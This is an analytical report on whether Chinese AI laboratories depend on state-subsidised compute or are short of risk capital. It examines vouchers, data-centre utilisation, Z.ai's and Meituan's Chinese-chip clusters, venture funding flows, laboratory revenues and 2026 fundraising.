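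*Liaowang* found that local governments were using vouchers mainly to attract companies from elsewhere. One software business in Jiangsu set up a joint venture in Shanghai after hearing that the city would subsidise its computing and find it a partner. Some officials and industry figures the magazine interviewed wanted cities to stop outbidding each other and find more uses for AI instead. A subsidy that only moves a company from one city to another does not add to the country's compute.

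### Electricity

Public investment in the grid has helped to make power cheap. Gordon notes that China has spent heavily on generating and transmitting electricity, which makes it easier to add data centres. Some cities go further, such as Jiujiang, which offers compute subsidies and rewards for electricity use, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). The city has also paid out 1.085 billion yuan from a 2 billion yuan guidance fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure.

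The value of an electricity discount to a laboratory depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. Suppose an H800 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At Inner Mongolia's price of 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 0.49 yuan an hour, or 7 US cents. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, free electricity would lower the rent by less than 4%.

For the owner of a very large data centre, the sums are different:

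1 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.35 yuan = about 3.1 billion yuan a year

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full load has an annual electricity bill of about three billion yuan, so cutting the price by a third would save its owner about a billion yuan. Such discounts are worth more to users of domestic chips, because Chinese processors do less work per watt than Nvidia's. Part of any saving would only offset the extra electricity those chips use.

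### State clouds and the national platform

The three state telecom operators probably have the most to offer a laboratory directly, since they build data centres and rent out the capacity. China Unicom opened a $390 million data centre in Qinghai that uses chips from Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips* (2025). In April 2026, China Telecom and Alibaba opened a centre in Shaoguan, in the south, with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu processors. They plan to expand it to 100,000 and let smaller businesses use it through China Telecom, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Alibaba and China Telecom Turn On 10,000-Chip AI Data Center*.

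These are large single clusters, which training requires. But the only customers named for Shaoguan are smaller businesses, and in the clearest known transaction between a telecom operator and a laboratory, the operator bought from the laboratory. A branch of China Telecom was almost certainly Z.ai's second-largest customer in 2025.

The national computing service platform is meant to pool scattered capacity. Xinhua describes a marketplace that is gradually connecting the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions. More than 200 suppliers use it to offer over 2,000 computing products to more than 10,000 business users. Shanghai has its own version, with about 140 EFLOPS of mixed processors (6% of the official national total). Companies there can use the machines first and pay later.

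A marketplace like this is useful to a start-up that needs 50 chips for a month. It is less useful to a frontier laboratory, because a network cannot make many small clusters work like one large one. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up about 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Sending one copy over a private line would take seven hours at one gigabit per second, and 43 minutes at ten times that speed. In ordinary training, the chips have to exchange updates after every step, typically within seconds.

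### Z.ai's data centre

The best evidence that a frontier laboratory is scaling on China's hardware base comes from Z.ai. On 20 July 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing one anonymous source, that the company had finished building a one-gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips only and had switched part of it on. Tom's Hardware, relaying the report, says Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) also cites people familiar with the matter, who said the centre would train Z.ai's models and serve them to users.

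Z.ai has a very large building and power supply, but perhaps only a small part of the compute they could support. The site had at least 10,000 chips installed at the time, according to CFi.CN's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026). Even if each chip uses two kilowatts including cooling, 10,000 would draw 20 megawatts, or 2% of the centre's one-gigawatt capacity. Using all of it would take about 500,000 chips. Huawei, the likely supplier, shipped around 812,000 to all its customers last year.

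The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* notes that Z.ai had not confirmed the report, and owning a cluster doesn't prove that Z.ai can train a frontier model efficiently. Z.ai has at least done some training on domestic hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, it reportedly trained GLM-5.2, its June model, entirely on Huawei's Ascend processors, though the analyst Paul Triolo says only that it trained "a version" of the model on them.

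None of these reports says who paid for the centre. Z.ai had by then raised billions of dollars on the Hong Kong stock market, and in September it set out to raise about $5 billion more, partly for computing infrastructure (Li, 2026, *Z.ai reloads with US$5 billion for China's AI race*). Days later, it raised its target for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 by 25%, to $3 billion. Li (2026) explains in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* that new financing had eased a compute shortage that had held back its growth.

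That sequence partly supports the optimistic view. Once Z.ai had money, it could find compute, so China's suppliers evidently had some to sell. But Z.ai had to pay for it with shareholders' money. The state contributed further up the supply chain, by financing the foundry that makes Huawei's processors. Public research also helped. Z.ai has bought XCore Sigma, a Chinese Academy of Sciences spin-off whose software makes it easier to use chips from different manufacturers together.

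### Meituan's training run

Meituan, the food-delivery group, has provided the most detailed account of large-scale training on Chinese chips. Its LongCat-2.0, released in June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for any one token. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, states that the model was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, and that training and deployment both ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of specialised AI chips. Meituan did not name its supplier, but *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company used Huawei's software for communication between chips.

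A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives the size of the run:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Yang (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, which processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. At that pace, training would take about five weeks, or 42 million chip-hours if every chip worked throughout. H800s running at a quarter of their peak speed would need about 11 million chip-hours, so each domestic chip would have done roughly a quarter as much work per hour as an H800. This may underestimate the domestic chips, because Meituan mentions only "millions" of chip-hours and may have used part of the cluster for other jobs.

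The engineers also had to deal with hardware failures, broken connections and memory shortages. According to Yang, they cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% with software that restarted failed jobs and adjusted the number of chips in use. Triolo told Gordon that training such a model on Chinese hardware "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when the American export controls began.

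Meituan's training run is good evidence that China's chip industry can support training near the frontier, at least for a company with Meituan's resources. Unlike an independent laboratory, Meituan has a large business to pay for its experiments, and it has not said who owns the cluster. The run is therefore not evidence that a laboratory could do the same cheaply on state-funded machines.

### Where other laboratories train

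People at China's laboratories gave a less encouraging account at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese companies still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100 and H200), which they accessed through partners abroad. Practitioners at the conference estimated that Huawei's processors were about two generations behind the leading foreign chips. Adapting models to domestic chips also took up engineers' time.

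These were conversations at a conference, and the account leaves out the speakers' names and how many of them held this view. Some had a reason to stress their dependence on foreign chips, because Chinese companies want the US to relax its restrictions, but admitting to offshore training could invite tighter controls. The one specific example, Moonshot's use of Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, is an allegation.

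Job advertisements are also evidence of which chips the laboratories use, because a company that asks for the wrong skills risks hiring the wrong people. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted an engineer to use software made for Nvidia's chips to speed up its main system for running language models. For another post, it gave priority to people who knew Huawei's and Cambricon's processors. Z.ai advertised that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth of the size of the company's largest. Wu and colleagues' best guess was that laboratories often use Chinese chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model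 learns from huge amounts of text.

The postings cannot show how many chips of each kind a company has, and they contain nothing about foreign clouds. They date from June, before the reports of Z.ai's data centre and a week before Meituan released its model, so "rarely" may already be out of date.

The laboratories' hiring shows where they expect to find capacity in China. Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud computing and acquire data centres. MiniMax, which told investors that it owned no training clusters, wanted staff to help build its own. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, one of the eight hubs in the national plan. A laboratory there would benefit from public investment in power lines and fast connections even if it owned all its servers. This infrastructure spending may be the most widespread form of state support for the laboratories' computing, and counts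 of vouchers or rental contracts would not include it.

Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, goes further, arguing that the national hubs support DeepSeek's own training and the running of its models. Hanso cites an announcement from the city of Wuhu that a DeepSeek model had gone live in its data-centre cluster in February 2025. By then, anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 model, so a city or a cloud company could have installed it without DeepSeek's involvement. Hanso also cites Qingyang, where the city government uses DeepSeek's model for public services. Public data centres clearly help Chinese models to spread, but these examples don't show that the laboratories get to use the machines.

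### Why data centres stood idle

While laboratories looked abroad for compute, many of China's new data centres were underused. Besides the 20–30% use that Wang reports, Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that only 34–41% of racks were in use at three western clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, against a national target of 60% for 2023. The two sets of figures may measure different things. A rack can be in use while its chips are idle, so the share of racks in use probably overstates how much of the computing capacity was used.

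Overbuilding is part of the explanation. Officials were keen to build, and so were some struggling property investors, who saw data centres as a place to put their money. The city of Zhongwei used to reward builders before anyone had found customers. It now pays only once a client has signed up and the equipment is in place.

Much of the capacity was also the wrong kind. The Beijing association found centres whose hardware or software could not run the work that eastern customers sent. A job written for AI processors cannot usefully run on a cluster of ordinary ones, and even two AI clusters may need different versions of the same program. Many western centres ended up storing data, so analysts changed the slogan "East Data, West Computing" to "East Data, West Storage".

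Distance added to the cost. A private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which made up 75% of the total bill for some jobs. Data from Qingyang travelled west to Lanzhou before going east. Cheap electricity can't offset the cost of transmission in jobs that move a lot of data.

Demand was changing too. China Securities Journal (2026) described a shift in February from training general models to training specialised ones and running them in applications, which makes reliability more important. Far fewer companies were still training general models. A centre planned in 2023 for one of China's 130 or so language models could easily have opened after its intended customer had abandoned the model.

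All the percentages describe 2025 or earlier, and demand has grown a great deal since, but some mismatch remained in 2026. *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026), a report by the state research institute CAICT, warned in April that incompatible chips, slow connections and poor matching of supply with demand were increasingly holding the industry back. In June, Chongqing's city government set a goal of significantly raising the use of its ordinary computing capacity.

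In July, Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it did not have enough compute to meet demand for its Kimi K3 model. If idle Chinese capacity had been a good substitute, Moonshot would have had a strong reason to rent it, though it may not have had time within days of the launch.

### Repairs in the five-year plan

The Chinese government has recognised the problem. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China identifies three remedies in the plan for 2026–2030: a national network to send work to underused data centres, more say for central planners over where new ones go, and a move by more companies and public bodies from their own small server rooms to large public clouds. Wang reports that the planning agency has also tightened its approval requirements.

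Schaefer argues that the government can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips, which is now an engineering problem, but can still get more out of the chips China has. She notes that about 28% of Chinese computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The source calls this a "cloud utilization rate", but it measures how widely organisations have adopted the cloud, so it does not mean that Chinese servers are 72% idle.

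Most of these measures would help ordinary businesses before they helped a frontier laboratory, though moving a hospital's or a ministry's work to a public cloud frees AI chips that would otherwise have gone into many small installations. The plan's commitment to explore "ultra-large" AI computing clusters, which Triolo describes in the same collection, has the most direct value for training. He adds that the government intends to support compute leasing and to buy computing services itself. A public buyer could give an operator the steady income to build a large cluster, but would also compete with the laboratories for time on it.

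### Training a model and serving its users

State-funded capacity is more likely to help laboratories serve models than train them. When a laboratory serves a model, each request can go to a separate group of chips, so a failure interrupts only some of the answers. Training requires thousands of chips to stay synchronised for weeks. This is consistent with how laboratories use Chinese chips. DeepSeek used them to run its V4-Pro model but not to train it, according to Shen, and Z.ai also uses them to answer users' requests.

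Older and smaller centres may still lack the memory to run the largest models. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs 1.6 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. That is the combined memory of 20 H100s, with no room left for users' conversations, so an ordinary eight-chip server could not hold it. The smaller models that most businesses run would fit much more easily.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking huge numbers of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, shown at the Shanghai conference, joins up to 8,192 processors. Graylin thinks this approach can speed up training at a high cost but does much less to reduce the cost of each token a model produces. The new system might therefore help the state clouds more with training, where they are weakest, than with lowering their prices for serving models.

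Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei, state-backed clouds, telecom operators, other state-owned companies and laboratories that need an entirely Chinese system. Z.ai could rent part of such a system from Huawei or a state cloud. Moonshot and Alibaba would probably start with serving, fine-tuning and spare capacity, and move their main pre-training to the new machines only if these proved reliable or Nvidia's became too hard to get.

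Even a state cloud that only served users could help with training by freeing a laboratory's Nvidia chips for research. Some research could also move to domestic clusters, since generating training data is much like serving users, and small experiments need far fewer linked chips than a final training run. This work takes up most research compute, so a laboratory could move much of it and keep its foreign chips for the largest runs, provided its engineers could maintain two versions of their software.

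For now, the view explains well how China acquired an alternative to Nvidia, and Z.ai has gained more from that alternative than any other laboratory. The evidence that laboratories grow by renting cheap capacity from the state is much weaker, because the vouchers are too small and no operator has named a frontier laboratory as a major tenant.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the telecom operators' rental contracts, or at least a list of their largest AI computing customers and the hours each bought. Z.ai and MiniMax already disclose what they spend on compute, and could provide the same information as customers by naming their cloud suppliers in their annual reports.

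For training, a laboratory would have to report how many chip-hours it used for each model, on which processors and in which country. A total for domestic chips is not enough, because nearly all of those hours could have been spent answering users. The price per chip-hour also matters. If a state cloud charges a laboratory the same as Alibaba does for equivalent work, it has added to the supply of computing power but has not subsidised that laboratory.

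Utilisation figures should record the hours AI chips worked, by cluster size and chip type, because a national average of 60% could combine full clusters near Beijing with empty ones in Gansu. Researchers would also need to know who owns and financed Z.ai's gigawatt centre and Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster. If a telecom operator or a local government paid for either, the case for this view would be much stronger.

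## The view that the laboratories are left short of capital

Z.ai could find compute once its shareholders had supplied the money. A more pessimistic view of China's funding pattern is that most laboratories never raise that money, because the state pays for shared hardware and for spreading AI through the economy, while frontier training needs investors who will risk billions on experiments, and Chinese markets have few of them. OpenAI and Anthropic together burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The largest funding round before 2026 that Tng and George list for a Chinese laboratory is the $1 billion Moonshot raised in February 2024.

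### The races China is paying for

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, lack compute because their capital is limited and export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. Even Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft's capital expenditure on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

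Part of Chan's explanation is that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to make factories, hospitals and public services work better. Many American companies, by contrast, are spending heavily to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same argument and describes the other contests: making models cheaper to run, getting more people to use them, and building them into cars, phones and robots. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in existing industries, and embodied AI is a key target of the national venture capital guidance fund.

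A hospital can usually make do with a model that is six months behind the best one. A government with these priorities has little reason to pay for a training run that might close the gap, even if it spends freely on the chips that run the hospital's model. Some people who run laboratories want more than that, and the Brookings essay mentions DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about general intelligence. If Chan is right about official aims, they would have to find most of the money outside the government.

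Chan also thinks that scarcity pushed the laboratories towards efficiency. They favour "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token, and they store numbers less precisely to save memory. We therefore can't tell from the efficiency of Chinese models whether the laboratories chose to compete on efficiency or couldn't afford the alternative. The testimony also doesn't separate the effect of scarce capital from that of scarce chips.

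### Where the risk capital went

Foreign venture firms used to supply much of China's risk capital. According to Wang, firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs financed the first internet giants, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. They also introduced staged investment, putting in more money as a young company proves itself.

The American and Chinese governments both helped to drive foreign investors away. Wang reports that deals with foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about a fifth in 2023. Washington threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges over an auditing dispute. In August 2023, President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The order took effect only in January 2025, but many firms split off or shrank their Chinese operations in anticipation. The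 value of funding rounds in mainland China with American venture backers fell by 52% in 2023, to $3.93 billion, according to S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024).

Chinese regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, then began investigating the ride-hailing company DiDi as it was listing in New York. DiDi later had to delist. Venture investors make money by selling shares after a listing, so they had less reason to invest. Domestic private capital could not make up for the lost investment, because new rules in 2018 had restricted the wealth-management products that were its largest source.

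State-owned capital took over, supplying 82% of new contributions to venture funds in 2024, but the total was small because venture fundraising fell that year to its lowest level in almost a decade. The usual terms also suit research badly, since they make equity close to a loan for a laboratory that expects years of losses. Missing a listing deadline or a valuation or revenue target can trigger a redemption clause. Wang reports that funds have begun to enforce these clauses aggressively, and that founders who can't pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

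The effect of foreign investors' departure on AI companies is less clear. Tng and George find that deals with foreign investors made up only 9–10% of the value of Chinese AI deals even at their peak, between 2018 and 2021. The share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025. Foreign investors may have preferred other industries, or PitchBook may count the Chinese arms of foreign firms as domestic. Either way, the 54.8% figure covers all Chinese venture capital and probably overstates what the laboratories lost directly.

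### Private money in the two countries

Private investors put far more money into AI in the United States than in China. Lee, in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised a combined total of about $172 billion, while all Chinese AI start-ups together raised a little over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion).

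That makes the three American companies' total more than ten times the Chinese total, but the two quarterly figures come from different databases. PitchBook, the source for the American companies, counted only $9.1 billion of Chinese AI venture deals up to 12 April. PitchBook's figures alone would put the ratio at about 19.

The type of funding matters as well as the amount. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists four main sources of finance for AI and related technology in 2025: companies' own investment, government budgets, bank lending, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. Independent laboratories depend mostly on selling shares because they have no profits to reinvest and little collateral for loans.

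State investors are also less prominent outside hardware. They supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which cites estimates by the American research firm Rhodium Group. In chips and servers their share was 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14%. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive round of state investment would probably still focus on chips rather than laboratories.

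### One laboratory's accounts

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, and their listing documents show what a laboratory needs the money for. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned $27 million and spent $312 million, by Epoch AI's count. Compute for research took 59% of the spending and staff 23%. The shortfall was:

$312 million − $27 million = $285 million in six months, or about $47.5 million a month

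Z.ai lost more than ten dollars for every dollar it earned. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) gives a similar figure for both Z.ai and MiniMax, but Epoch AI's figures put MiniMax's loss at about five dollars. The difference is probably due to paper losses on financial liabilities, which Epoch AI leaves out. Anthropic earned far more relative to its costs, with revenue of about $4.5 billion and expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, according to press reports.

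Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025. If final training runs took 12.3% of that, the share Denain and Wu attribute to them, they cost about $27 million. An investor who budgeted only for the final runs would have covered about an eighth of the spending on research compute.

A company behind the frontier should be able to save on this by seeing which ideas worked for others and skipping many of the experiments. Final training runs should then take up a larger share of its research compute. Denain and Wu tested this with the three companies for which they had data. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. Regardless of these shares, OpenAI spent far more in dollars than the other two, with about $5 billion going to research compute in 2024.

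Z.ai's listing raised $559 million, according to Tng and George. At its early 2025 rate of losses, that would have lasted just under a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $559 million would have covered about five days of that spending.

Z.ai's position then changed quickly. Its cost of sales was 702 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after those costs) was about 26%, which implies revenue of roughly 950 million yuan. It spent more than twice that revenue on research. The shortfall was therefore at least 1.65 billion yuan, or about $240 million, before sales and administrative costs. The $4 billion share offering that Z.ai launched in July would cover about eight years of losses at that rate if it sold in full.

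By September, Z.ai had enough money to survive but needed much more to grow as fast as it wanted. It would need about 500,000 chips to fill its one-gigawatt data centre. Assuming each chip cost $10,000, including its share of the server, the total would be $5 billion, about as much as the company set out to raise that month.

### How the laboratories earn money

More revenue would reduce Chinese laboratories' need for investors, but they earn little. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives the underlying figures, annualised by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

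These add up to $11 billion, against $105 billion for the two American companies. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI income. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) also notes that Anthropic books the full price when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI books only its own share. The gap could also be larger, since China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives only $500 million for DeepSeek.

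Epoch AI's report divides the Chinese firms' income into five streams. Consumer apps have the largest audience but make almost no profit. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and the business had a gross margin of 4.7%. About 6% of those users paid, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. Chinese users are therefore no more reluctant to pay, but they pay less. A standard package for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20 a month.

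Developers also pay for access to models online, but most Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models, so other companies can sell access to them too. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on the OpenRouter marketplace at half price on 26 August and released the model for download the same day. Twelve other companies were offering it a day later, and 26 by mid-September, eight of them more cheaply than Z.ai. In twenty days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek is estimated to receive about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

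Custom installations for companies and governments have better margins, about 49% at Z.ai in 2025. But Z.ai has cut back on them because each one must be delivered and maintained separately, so costs don't fall much as the business grows. Licence fees are the newest source of income. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from it. It is still uncertain whether copyright law protects a model's parameters.

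The fifth stream is indirect and open mainly to companies with another business. Free models bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. ByteDance's video generator makes short dramas cheaper to produce, and the producers buy advertisements on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app. DeepSeek has neither a cloud business nor an advertising platform. Releasing models for free helps China in Chan's race for users, but it gives up revenue that could have paid for an independent laboratory's next training run.

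This complicates the claim that Chinese capital markets are failing the laboratories. Companies that earn a tenth as much as their American rivals would struggle to raise as much money anywhere, and Chinese investors have paid more for each dollar of revenue. According to 凤凰网's account of the Rhodium estimates, OpenAI was valued at about 34 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic at 21 times, compared with 46 times for Z.ai, 50 for Moonshot and 163 for DeepSeek. Part of the premium reflects growth, since Z.ai's annualised revenue rose about twentyfold between January and August. Even so, a shortage of good laboratories to invest in seems to describe mid-2026 better than a shortage of investors.

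### What the technology groups spend

The model teams inside Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance don't have to sell shares, but they face the same limits as their parent companies. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) puts Alibaba's capital expenditure at 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the following quarter alone, and that Tencent spent 52.8 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

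ByteDance is private, so its spending is harder to measure. Rhodium Group expects AI capital expenditure by China's main technology and telecom companies to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about double the 2025 level. It says ByteDance's upgraded plan is the largest single contributor to the increase. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year. If they kept up that pace and the state telecom operators spent 95 billion on computing, at most about 420 billion of Rhodium's total would be left for ByteDance, Huawei and the smaller companies.

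An older explanation blames the technology groups themselves for low spending. In 2025 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated an essay by the Jinduan Research Institute for an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*. According to the essay, seven Chinese internet companies spent 630 billion yuan on capital expenditure in five years, while four American ones spent 5.36 trillion. The American companies spent six times as much as the Chinese ones in 2020 and ten times as much in 2024. Jinduan calls export controls an "excuse" and accuses the Chinese companies of handing profits to shareholders instead of investing them. In 2024, Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment, more than double its capital expenditure.

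Jinduan also argues that low investment and low use of AI reinforce each other, because a data centre earns little when few businesses use AI. Ding doubted the evidence. He could not confirm the claim that under 15% of Chinese companies had adopted AI, and he found it odd that the list of companies included the video platform Kuaishou but not ByteDance. The Tencent figures do at least show that the company had cash in 2024 that it chose not to invest.

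Most of that slack is gone. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's quarterly profit fell by 75%, according to Lee, and in August it raised about $10.2 billion for AI by selling new shares.

American technology groups are also running short of cash, but they can borrow more easily. Five of them raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, mainly by selling long-term bonds. Rhodium Group found that Chinese AI companies rely on equity and bank loans and have not yet turned to bonds. In September, the rating agency Moody's wrote that Chinese cloud companies have smaller revenues and profits and less financial flexibility than their American peers, in a report quoted in 财新网's *穆迪：中国云厂商AI资本支出暴增 仍低于美国同行* (2026).

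| Billions of US dollars | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| Raised in first quarter of 2026: three American laboratories, all Chinese AI start-ups | 172 | 16.2 | 11 |
| Annualised AI revenue, autumn 2026: two American companies, six Chinese ones | 105 | 11 | 10 |
| AI capital expenditure, 2026 | About 800 | 139 | 6 |

The gap is narrowest in capital expenditure, where large companies and state operators do much of the spending, and widest in private investment. This is consistent with risk capital being scarcer in China than money for hardware. But the private investment figure of 23 is from 2025, and the laboratories' fundraising has changed more since then than anything else in the table.

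### The money that arrived in 2026

The claim that the laboratories lacked capital was accurate in 2025. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors that year, according to 凤凰网, while Z.ai and MiniMax alone were spending about 7.5 billion a year. But in the first eight months of 2026, the same four raised 179 billion yuan through listings and private rounds.

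Even that total is too low for the year. DeepSeek's two rounds and the money Moonshot had raised by May come to 183 billion, so the total must leave out at least part of DeepSeek's second round. The known amounts for the five independent laboratories add up to a higher figure.

| Laboratory | Billions of yuan | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 156.5 | Two private rounds |
| Z.ai | About 31 | January listing, and July share offering if it sold in full |
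| Moonshot | 26.5 | Private rounds up to May |
| StepFun | 5 | January round |
| MiniMax | About 4 | January listing |
| **Total** | **About 223** | |

The total raised, about $33 billion, is almost twelve times what five laboratories would have spent in a year if each had spent the average of what Z.ai and MiniMax spent in 2025. It omits Z.ai's September fundraising and anything Moonshot raised after May. Investors valued Moonshot at about $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion in August 2026. DeepSeek turned some investors away.

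These sums are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of capital, but they depend on investor sentiment. Fortune (2026) describes a listed laboratory, apparently Z.ai, whose market value at times passed 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion) in July, on revenue of $106 million the year before. Its shares then fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. At the peak, Z.ai could have raised $4 billion by selling about 3% of the company, whereas in January it had sold 8.5% to raise $559 million. A laboratory that needs money after the market falls will get much worse terms, which is why Rhodium Group thinks continued expansion probably depends on equity markets.

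DeepSeek also accounts for 70% of the total raised. The other four raised about $10 billion, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter.

### Whether Chinese laboratories need as much

A laboratory with lower costs can spend less without being short of money. In *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, Li (2026) estimates that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train. Lee notes that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March, although BOFIT cites an Epoch AI comparison in which Chinese models were about seven months behind. Some of the saving comes from learning from competitors. Chan told the committee that Chinese laboratories had trained on the outputs of American models, but that this doesn't fully explain their progress.

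Moody's makes a related point about data centres. It expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend roughly six times as much as their Chinese peers in 2026. But land and construction are cheaper in China, so each megawatt of capacity costs less to build, and a gap measured in money overstates the gap in what gets built. Figures from the International Energy Agency, which Caixin Global reports alongside this, suggest how large the difference could be:

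United States: 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 100 by 2030, an increase of 48

China: 28 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 67 by 2030, an increase of 39

The United States would add only about a quarter more gigawatts of data-centre capacity than China, but these figures measure electrical power and cover data centres of every kind. Chips account for much of the cost of an AI data centre, and cheap land does not lower their price. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States received about seven times as much of the AI compute produced since 2022 as China did, while Jinduan's spending ratio for 2024 was ten. Lower costs may therefore have narrowed the compute gap a little, but by far less than the electricity figures imply.

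Efficiency also makes up for a lack of money only temporarily. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so a richer American competitor can adopt them and still run more experiments.

### Which laboratories are still short

Every Chinese laboratory is short of capital compared with the leading American companies. Even the roughly $23 billion DeepSeek raised in its two rounds would pay for only seven months of Anthropic's compute at the autumn rate. Alibaba and ByteDance can spend more, but their model teams have to compete with the rest of their companies for cash, and Alibaba no longer has much to spare.

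The shortage is much narrower when measured against what the laboratories were spending a year earlier. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all raised sums that would have seemed impossible in 2025, because investors know their names and their models sell abroad. MiniMax has less, but it can raise more through its stock-market listing. The companies in real difficulty are those without a famous model, a listing or a rich parent company. According to Wang, many of the model developers founded in the rush of 2023 are accepting lower valuations, changing business or closing.

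New entrants face the same problem. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to Tng and George, as investors moved to larger and more established companies. DeepSeek did not need early-stage investors because its founder owned a hedge fund. A new research team without such a backer would have to raise money in the part of the market that has shrunk most.

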